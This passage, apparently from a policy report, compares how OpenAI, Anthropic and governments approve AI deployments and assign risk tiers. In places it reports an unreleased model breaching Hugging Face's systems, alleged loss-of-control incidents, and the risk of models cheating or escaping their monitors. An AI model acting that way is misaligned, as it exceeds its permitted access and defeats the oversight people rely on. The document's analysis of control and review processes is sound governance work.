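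The framework also has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair works with leadership on any immediate response. Because the fast track is meant for responding to danger, a product team could not properly use it to get a launch approved sooner.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) illustrates how quickly the company can reach a finding. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and worrying results from a few days of tests. The framework demands safeguards at the Critical level even during development. In response, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Eleven days later,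 many of the research jobs involving Astra were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

European law adds another overseer at OpenAI but does not change who approves deployments. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The document covers smaller disasters than the 2025 framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for further detail on who approves deployments.

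The SAG also relies on other staff to run the tests and write the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the company did spread the testing and reporting across other teams, the SAG could still receive both reports, but it might be harder to tell who was responsible for a weak one.

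### OpenAI adds a review before internal use

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the announcement to the finding about Astra and to a breach in which a different unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the breach. The breach showed the limits of a gate placed just before release, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

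In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process with three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

At each review, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it is about to get. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends heavily on the sandbox and monitoring. Once employees use the model with real files and tools, a sandbox offers less protection, and the model's own behaviour matters more.

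OpenAI also evaluates whether monitors can reliably detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Two models that cheat equally often could therefore pose different risks, and reviewers would have reason to put tighter limits on the one that is harder to monitor.

The November account is less specific about who decides. In it, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee, whereas the 2025 framework requires the SAG to assess every deployment within its scope. The two documents might be consistent if, for instance, safety staff handle routine internal reviews and the SAG handles the important ones. But "may" doesn't commit OpenAI to that division of work, or to sending any particular internal deployment to the SAG.

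Even the new review before internal use comes too late to prevent an accident during training or testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, but is still working on a framework for it.

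OpenAI lets staff much further down the organisation stop training or testing in an emergency. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without waiting for the chief executive, unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group's doubts have no effect unless leadership accepts them.

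OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI had already decided to replace the old thresholds but was still using them to assess Astra, the first model it thought might be Critical. At the time, it was planning to release Astra with restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

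### Anthropic's approval chain

Anthropic organises its decisions around a document called a Risk Report, which covers many models at once. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets out how the company produces and approves one:

1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
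3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission.

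The report must include test results for each model and describe the safeguards. It estimates the residual risk for each way a catastrophe might happen, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The two approvers therefore have to consider more than whether a model has crossed a threshold. They could accept a serious risk if they thought the benefits were large enough, especially since version 3 of the policy dropped an earlier commitment to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did.

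Anthropic sends the board the criticism along with the report, so directors can see what the approvers knew. If an engineer wrote that the cyber tests were too easy and the chief executive approved the report anyway, the board and the Trust should both find out. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, and almost all other staff get a version with few redactions.

#### When the case depends on marginal risk

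The chain changes when an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what comparable systems already impose, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report. For example, a report might conclude that a new model could help terrorists build a weapon, but argue that holding it back would prevent little harm because rival models with weaker safeguards can already do the same.

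There is good reason to be stricter about this argument because almost any developer can make it, and each new release raises the level of risk that the next company can point to. If Anthropic relies on such an argument when absolute risk across the industry is high, it must therefore compare itself with competitors, describe the benefits, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

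OpenAI allows a similar argument under different limits. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions don't require approval from anyone new.

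One weakness in Anthropic's rule is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority it limits, may decide whether it applies. That depends on whether marginal risk plays a "major role". The policy doesn't explicitly assign that decision, but it makes the officer responsible for judgement calls about the policy's interpretation.

#### When outsiders must review the report

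Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and, in its public version, omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers.

The outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could arrive up to 37 days after the directors receive the report, and the executives will ordinarily have made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review take place before the board's.

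### Releases between Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so most new models will come out between reports. Suppose one report appears on March 1 and the next on September 1. Anthropic's rules would treat three new models differently:

- In April the company releases a slightly better model. It publishes a system card, a document about the model's tests and behaviour that accompanies each release. The September report will cover the model if it is still available to the public.
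- In May it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks when it releases it.
- In June it determines that a model its own staff are using could pose much higher risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed. It has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

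The September report would also have to describe how Anthropic decided to let staff use the June model and discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable.

Risk Reports go through drafting, criticism and joint approval. For a model released between reports, the main rule is that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The certification gate for the April model could therefore be one officer's approval, based on a new system card and the March report. A report can describe the situation 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later, so its information could be about seven months old when Anthropic replaces it.

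A regular report does help with gradual change. An earlier system card can count as a public analysis of a model's risks, so if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release may require a separate analysis. Five improvements of 10% compound to 61%, and a report on all the models together is a chance to notice the total. OpenAI's two reports instead concern a particular deployment, so reviewers know exactly which system they are judging. But a run of small updates may never go back to the SAG unless one of them brings an unexpectedly large jump in capability.

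### How the procedures compare

| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Each deployment within the framework's scope | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for big jumps in capability or risk |
| Who drafts | Staff, who write a Capabilities Report and, where needed, a Safeguards Report | Internal experts, who write the Risk Report |
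| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Can reverse a decision | Hears of the decision afterwards, but must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can change the rules | Chief executive or a designated person, on the SAG's advice | Board, in consultation with the Trust |
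| What the public sees | Scope of testing, capability results, reasons for the decision and, for the most capable models, safeguards | Redacted Risk Report, system cards and any extra analyses |

Who can change the rules may matter as much as who decides on deployment. At OpenAI, a chief executive who found a requirement inconvenient could change the framework through the same process that approves a deployment, though the board could reverse the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can only propose changes, which the board must approve.

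Other large developers also kept the decision inside the company in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or to their delegates. Meta left it to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Google DeepMind required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. This is closer to a binding review, although the body's members still work for the company.

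### Should the reviewers have a veto?

Critics object that the reviewers only advise the executives they are supposed to restrain. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues analysed OpenAI's framework using affordance theory, which examines what actions an object or text requires, encourages, allows or prevents. They concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

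The text largely supports them. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a highly capable model, but the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and can do so against the SAG's advice or without it. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the 2025 version clearly better than the one before, but makes the related criticism that its sections on safeguards don't commit the company to much, because they generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. If the framework had required, for example, 95% confidence that a monitor catches nine attacks in ten, outsiders could at least check whether an approval met the standard.

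OpenAI has since stated more firmly, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The document is also OpenAI's official framework under California law, which gives the company more reason to follow it. However, OpenAI still judges for itself what is acceptable, so the problem that Coggins and colleagues identified remains.

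The US banking guidance, which calls for critics with expertise, independence and standing, is a useful standard for judging the SAG. The SAG may well have the expertise. Its independence is weaker because a member who often opposed launches could lose the seat after a year, and its standing depends on whether the chief executive listens. NASA gives its reviewers more power shortly before a rocket launch, when one person who doesn't answer "Go" can stop the countdown.

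#### The case for executive control

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy contains an explicit defence of leaving the decision with executives, but some reasons are fairly clear from the rules. One is speed, since OpenAI's ban on filibusters stops a divided committee from holding up a decision. Speed can also help safety, because a chief executive who learns of a serious danger can halt a deployment without waiting for the committee to meet.

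Executives can also weigh considerations that a safety committee may not be able to judge. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies could set the pace. Whether that is true in a particular case depends on what competitors are doing and what Anthropic could achieve with a stronger model. A group that only reads test results can't answer those questions, but they are also the questions on which revenue and rivalry are most likely to affect an executive's judgement.

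The person who approves a model also controls the money. OpenAI's framework makes leadership responsible for funding safeguards. A committee could demand better monitoring, but only an executive can assign the engineers and computing power to build it. If the roles were separate, a committee could set requirements without the resources to meet them, and executives could blame the committee for the delay.

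These are good reasons for an executive to take part in the decision, but weaker reasons for letting one executive overrule the reviewers. The company could let the SAG block a release and let the chief executive appeal to the board. At present, if the SAG objects and the chief executive disagrees, the model is released unless the board intervenes. With a veto and an appeal, the board would still have the final say, but it would have to hear the objection before anyone could use the model. This would cause some delay, including for models that turn out to be safe.

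Anthropic's arrangement provides a partial check, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together. If both must agree, the officer has a veto. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and an officer who depends on the chief executive for the job may be reluctant to refuse. Anthropic supports stronger checks in principle. It thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It also recommends that, for systems that can automate AI research, every frontier developer have controls that would stop even its own chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use.

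#### Do executives follow the advice?

Executives sometimes delay major work for safety. As of August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. These decisions are some evidence that an advisory system doesn't always give way to commercial pressure. But they followed a public breach of another company's systems, so they don't show how executives would respond to a private warning.

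California's attorney general takes a much harsher view. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Even if a court accepts these allegations, they may not show whether the SAG gave good advice that leadership ignored or missed the problems itself. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups work with its internal models and systems, which may produce better evidence.

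The most direct evidence would be a record of how often leadership has overruled the SAG. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for a deployment decision, but its list of what it will publish omits the SAG's recommendation. Employees can already request a summary of that recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Publishing the same summary with each major release would let outsiders see when OpenAI had released a model against the SAG's advice, without reducing the chief executive's authority.

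## What changes between low-risk and high-risk tiers?

A company that releases a few frontier models a year can write a long report and convene a committee for each one, but a government department with 200 small AI tools can't, and most of those tools don't need it. Organisations therefore sort systems into risk tiers. The tier determines how deeply the team must test the system, how independent the reviewer must be, who may approve it, what the team must document and how often someone must review it again.

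Governments mostly assign a risk tier to a use before testing begins, while frontier developers assign one to a model after seeing its test results. The same language model can therefore be in a high tier at its developer and in the lowest tier at a government department that uses it to search the staff handbook.

### How a system gets its tier

Most schemes set the tier by how bad a mistake could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect and how much the system does without a person. The furniture shop's refund agent acts alone, which points to a higher tier, but with the cap a wrong refund costs at most $50. A tool that advises officials on whether to stop someone's disability benefit belongs in a higher tier, even if an official makes every decision, because the claimant could lose their home before an appeal succeeds.

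The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who gets a permit. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points a system receives determines which of four levels it falls into, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

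Because the points are added together, low-risk answers can dilute high-risk ones. Of the 169 points available, questions about impact account for 52, the type of decision for 8 and data for 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type, and the best possible answers elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. Real systems with such serious effects usually handle personal data, so they would score higher, but the total can still obscure a serious risk, just as an average test score can hide a dangerous failure.

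Mitigation can also move a system down a level. A team that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which is Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd lowers its score to 48%, which is Level II. Some credit is reasonable because audit trails and appeal routes reduce risk, but here a single point removes a layer of oversight.

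The tool's treatment of missing information is harder to defend. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it rewards teams for not knowing about risks, because a team that hasn't found out how its system performs for disabled applicants could end up in a lower level than one that checked and found a problem.

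Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design, so they know which requirements to plan for, and again before launch. They publish the second version.

### What Canada requires at each level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches requirements to the four levels. Level I decisions usually have brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible and permanent ones. The main differences in the 2023 version were these:

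| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
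| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Level II doesn't require approval from anyone in particular. Level III requires approval from the deputy head, who is the most senior official in the department, and Level IV requires it from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, so some details of the table may have changed. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior accountability and better testing and monitoring among the changes. One gap in the requirements for the lowest tier also seems to have narrowed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve every impact assessment, and the current questionnaire instructions refer to a duty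 to approve assessments as well as review them.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, experts check the questionnaire first. If its answers don't match the other documents, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, because a wrong level would mean applying the wrong requirements. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself, and separate minor problems from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. Levels II and III need one report, while Level IV needs at least two independent ones, so a second group can disagree with the first in writing.

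Peer review cannot catch the error when a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, because Level I systems get no peer review.

### US federal agencies: one threshold and several exceptions

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, set the current rules for US federal agencies. It divides AI uses into two tiers, "high-impact" and all others. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure.

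Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. If the agency can't see inside a supplier's model, it must still test the model, for example by sending queries and studying the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs.

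After launch, agencies must also monitor the system, train staff, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, offer timely human review or appeal to people harmed by a decision. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

The memorandum has three ways around some or all of this:

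- For uses on a list that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official can determine in writing that a particular system doesn't meet the definition. The official notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can overturn the determination.
- The chief AI officer can waive individual requirements for a system if meeting them would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.
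- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still follow the practices where it can and, when possible, let people opt out.

A waiver of a requirement gets closer scrutiny than a determination that a system isn't high-impact, although the waiver usually removes fewer requirements. Suppose an agency wants to use AI to prioritise disability claims. If it asks to waive the appeal requirement, the chief AI officer must decide personally, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. If an official instead determines that the tool isn't high-impact, none of the high-impact requirements apply, and OMB sees the determination only if it asks. The agency must publish a summary of either decision, as far as the law allows, which gives outsiders something to challenge.

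Under one provision, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so adding an official who clicks "approve" doesn't automatically lower the tier. Agencies can still argue about what counts as a "principal basis". If a caseworker reads an AI risk score alongside ten other documents, whether the score is a principal basis depends on how much it influences the caseworker, which the agency may not have measured.

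The broad design stayed the same after a change of administration. M-25-21 replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, also combined risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and waivers.

### The European Union and the banks

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. High-risk systems include those used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

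A high-risk system reaches the market by one of two main routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it conforms. Under the other route, a notified body (an outside organisation designated by a national authority) examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. Most of the listed uses take the internal route. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards, in which case it can choose either route. Regulated products go through the assessment that their own safety laws require.

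A high-risk classification in Europe brings more duties and paperwork but often no outside reviewer. The provider of a recruitment tool can certify it alone, whereas a Canadian department would need an expert review for a system at Level II. European providers can also conclude that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document their reasons, and the system can't profile people.

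The 2024 text applied these duties from August 2, 2026 for listed uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A provider should check the latest text before relying on these dates.

Under SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on bank model risk, each bank sorts its own models into tiers and should put more effort into those with more at stake. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank has to define its own tiers for an agent that moves customers' money, although the bank's general risk controls still apply.

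### Two systems go through the same scheme

The UK reference model from CDDO has four tiers, R1 to R4, and quantifies many of the differences between them. Suppose a department proposes two systems based on the same language model. One, in tier R1, helps staff search the internal handbook. The other, in tier R3, reads benefit claims and decides which ones officials should see first.

| | Handbook search (R1) | Benefits triage (R3) |
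|---|---|---|
| Testing | Basic offline evaluation | Formal validation, expert panels and extensive adversarial testing |
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 92% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 15 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Most unsupported claims allowed | 10% | 2% |
| Who is accountable | Product owner | Departmental assurance board |
| Way to contest a result | Email address | Defined appeal |
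| Editing the prompt | A colleague reviews and logs the change | A change board approves it, then a small group of users tries it |
| Retraining the model | Compare results with the old version | Repeat the full evaluation, with expert review |

Both teams test the model on 1,000 cases, and it gets 900 right. The handbook tool passes easily with 90%, but the triage tool fails because it needs 92%. The triage tool would have passed if its owner had classified it as R2, where the minimum is 85%.

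Higher tiers also need more test cases, because their tests must detect smaller differences. Suppose the triage tool is 92% accurate for each of two groups of claimants. With 100 cases from each group, the measured accuracies will differ by more than five points about 15% of the time by chance. With 1,000 cases from each, that almost never happens. A team that reuses the R1 test plan and changes only the pass thresholds could therefore fail a fair system or pass an unfair one.

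Percentages can also make a high tier look stricter than it is. If the department receives 100,000 claims a year, 92% accuracy allows 8,000 mistakes. If staff asked the handbook tool 20,000 questions and it got 30% wrong, it would make 6,000 mistakes, most of which would waste only a few minutes. The R3 minimum might be acceptable if an error delays a claim by a day, but not if it delays emergency support by a month.

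### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Frontier developers test a model before assigning it a tier based on what it can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets out two tiers. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a "Critical" model poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a person |
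| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

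A model that is High in any of the three areas needs strong security controls, mainly to prevent theft. If it is High only in self-improvement, those controls are enough. If it is High in either of the other two areas, it also needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Before large-scale internal use, a model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own harmful actions, because it might be able to break out of the systems that monitor it.

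At the Critical level, the duties begin during development. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be sufficient, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had. This default is safe in principle, but it puts the company under pressure to write the missing standard while a valuable model is on hold.

OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so the threshold doesn't rise as capable AI becomes common. In 2025 it removed its "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its operations. Models below High are still tested, but the framework requires no particular safeguards for them. Because High is the only threshold below Critical, a small error in measuring a model's capability can decide whether the framework requires extensive safeguards or none.

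### Why Anthropic stopped listing controls for future levels

Anthropic once planned a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, defined each level as a set of measures for deploying a model and protecting its weights. Under ASL-2, which then applied to all its models, the company published model cards, trained models to avoid harm, enforced its usage policy and protected the weights against most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights against determined non-state attackers. ASL-4 security would also protect them against states.

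Capability thresholds determined when a model had to move up a tier. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it treated the model as having crossed the threshold, added the ASL-3 safeguards and tested again to confirm that ASL-4 wasn't necessary. Uncertainty therefore moved a model up a tier, whereas an unanswered risk question in Canada has the opposite effect.

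The higher tiers were mostly undefined. Anthropic expected that a model able to substantially help a state weapons programme would need ASL-4, but said it would give the details of that standard in a later update.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, keeps the levels as labels for safeguards already in use but no longer specifies controls for the higher ones. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For help with known biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that the model doesn't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it or steal it. For new weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams with expert staff. Anthropic expects that to require stronger safeguards but doesn't specify which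 ones.

The policy's history supports the complaint about rigidity. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule about spending 1% of computing power on elicitation, along with other specific methods, because it had found that such rules can become outdated. In March 2025 it concluded that dangerous capabilities don't naturally develop together. A model might be very good at cyberattacks and mediocre at biology, so a single level for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

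Outsiders find an argument harder to check than a list. An auditor can confirm whether a company keeps its weights on isolated machines, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a case is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Its new approach depends much more on capable, independent reviewers than the old one did, although version 3 requires outside review only in limited circumstances. Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. A threshold in that table therefore doesn't bind the company as an ASL requirement did.

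Fixed lists still make sense for the handbook tool and thousands of systems like it, where people know roughly what can go wrong.

### How systems end up in the wrong tier

The people who assign the tier often want a low one. In the UK reference model, the service or product owner is accountable for the classification, with lawyers and the data protection officer consulted. The owner of the triage tool could sincerely describe it as helping staff sort their work, without mentioning what happens to the people at the bottom of the queue. That description sounds like R2, and the tool's 90% accuracy would then be good enough.

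Splitting a system has the same effect. A benefits service could use one tool to extract facts from medical letters, another to estimate whether a claim is genuine, and a third to draft the decision. Under M-25-21, each team could argue that its tool isn't the principal basis for the outcome, even if officials accept almost everything the three tools produce together. Canada's rules are harder to evade because they also cover tools that only assist a human decision-maker. But each tool would still be scored separately, so all three could be rated Level I even if the decision they produce together warrants a Level III review. The remedy is to assign the tier to the whole decision and apply it to every tool that contributes.

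Agencies can also use pilots to avoid the higher tier. M-25-21 doesn't limit how many users an exempt pilot can have or how long it can last, so a chief AI officer who keeps certifying extensions could leave a high-impact system outside the full requirements for years. Setting a fixed end date, and allowing renewal only after the agency completes the impact assessment, would close most of this gap.

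There is little evidence on how often systems are under-classified, and much of it is indirect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* left questions about scoring, and about whether the measures for low-impact projects are adequate, for future reviews. In the fourth review, Secretariat officials proposed that departments send them a signed summary of compliance before launch, to increase and verify compliance. Both reviews suggest that the officials in charge saw weaknesses, but neither shows how many systems were assigned the wrong level.

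An inexpensive audit could give a better answer. Independent assessors would complete the questionnaire again for a random sample of Level I systems, using the original documents. If they re-scored 60 systems and none moved up, the department could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of its Level I systems belonged at a higher level. If six moved up, it would have good reason to re-score the rest.

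### When an update changes the tier

A system can move into a higher-risk tier without any change to its software. Suppose the department puts the handbook tool on its public website, and people start asking it whether they qualify for benefits. The model and prompt are the same, but the tool now gives advice with real consequences, so it belongs in R3.

CDDO's five triggers for a new check would not cover a new audience, because they all concern changes to the model, its instructions or its documents. The reference model calls for reassessment after a "material change", but the team would have to realise that a new audience counts as one. M-25-21 is clearer, because its definition of a significant modification includes changes to a system's context, scope or purpose that make earlier evaluations misleading. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*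 also calls for a new impact assessment after significant modifications, to check whether new requirements apply.

A team should also check that a system's tier still fits before deciding how carefully to review an update, because CDDO sets the depth of each update review by tier. If the team adds benefit rules to the handbook tool while it is still R1, the scheme requires only a spot check on quality.

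Frontier developers also have to account for small improvements that add up over many releases. In version 2.2, Anthropic therefore compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, rather than with the last release. It required a new assessment when effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. If each release increased effective compute by half, the third would reach 3.4 times the baseline and the fourth 5.1 times, so the fourth would trigger an assessment. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would show a 1.5-fold increase every time, which would never reach the fourfold threshold.

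OpenAI is less strict about models derived from one rated below High. Smaller or fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but someone still has to check whether there is such a reason.

A company can also change a model's tier by rewriting the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research for the second time in four months. It clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress is a sign that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. The argument is reasonable, and the company published the change, but a revision like this could move a model near the threshold into a different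 tier without another test.

### Does heavy review hold back harmless systems?

According to CDDO, the most common failure in government departments is that they don't deploy AI at all, because nobody is sure what counts as good enough. CDDO gives no figures, and it has a reason to emphasise the problem because it wants to speed up adoption. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review. If a tool would save staff 300 hours a month, a three-month review would delay 900 hours of savings, and the reviewers' time would be extra. That may be justified for a system that decides who receives disability payments, but a handbook search tool is unlikely to cause harm serious enough to justify it.

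More frequent review can also make the review worse. Anthropic used to repeat its comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

CDDO's main remedy is a set of pre-approved patterns for R1 and R2 uses, which teams can deploy with standard controls and without a special board meeting. M-25-21 similarly tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Both save time by reusing an earlier judgement, which works as long as the new system matches the old one.

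CDDO's low tier, R1, requires more than it first appears to. Seven commitments apply to every live service. They include completed privacy and equality assessments, dashboards for accuracy, fairness and cost, and tests that cover dialects and disability. Elsewhere, the reference model requires only a "legal screen" at R1. A cautious team building the handbook tool would probably follow the longer list, and might reasonably decide that the tool wasn't worth the effort. A less demanding list for R1 would help, provided the department also re-scored a sample of R1 systems to catch any that belonged in a higher tier.

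## How does a conditional pass work?

The furniture shop's refund agent got a conditional pass, with a $50 cap, a weekly log check and an expiry date. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some of their riskiest models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, in a similar way. Conditions let an organisation use a system that isn't safe enough for unrestricted release, but some conditions can only detect harm after it has happened.

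### Six kinds of condition

The shop could attach every common kind of condition to its agent.

| Kind of condition | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Limit on users, uses, tools or volume | Refunds of up to $50 without approval, on furniture orders only |
| Safeguard that must be live first | The payment system already sends larger refunds to staff on launch day |
| Monitoring with alert levels | One wrongful refund goes into the weekly report, and a cluster from one customer alerts staff at once |
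| Duty to collect missing evidence | Count the manipulative customers in the first month |
| Expiry date | Approval ends after 90 days |
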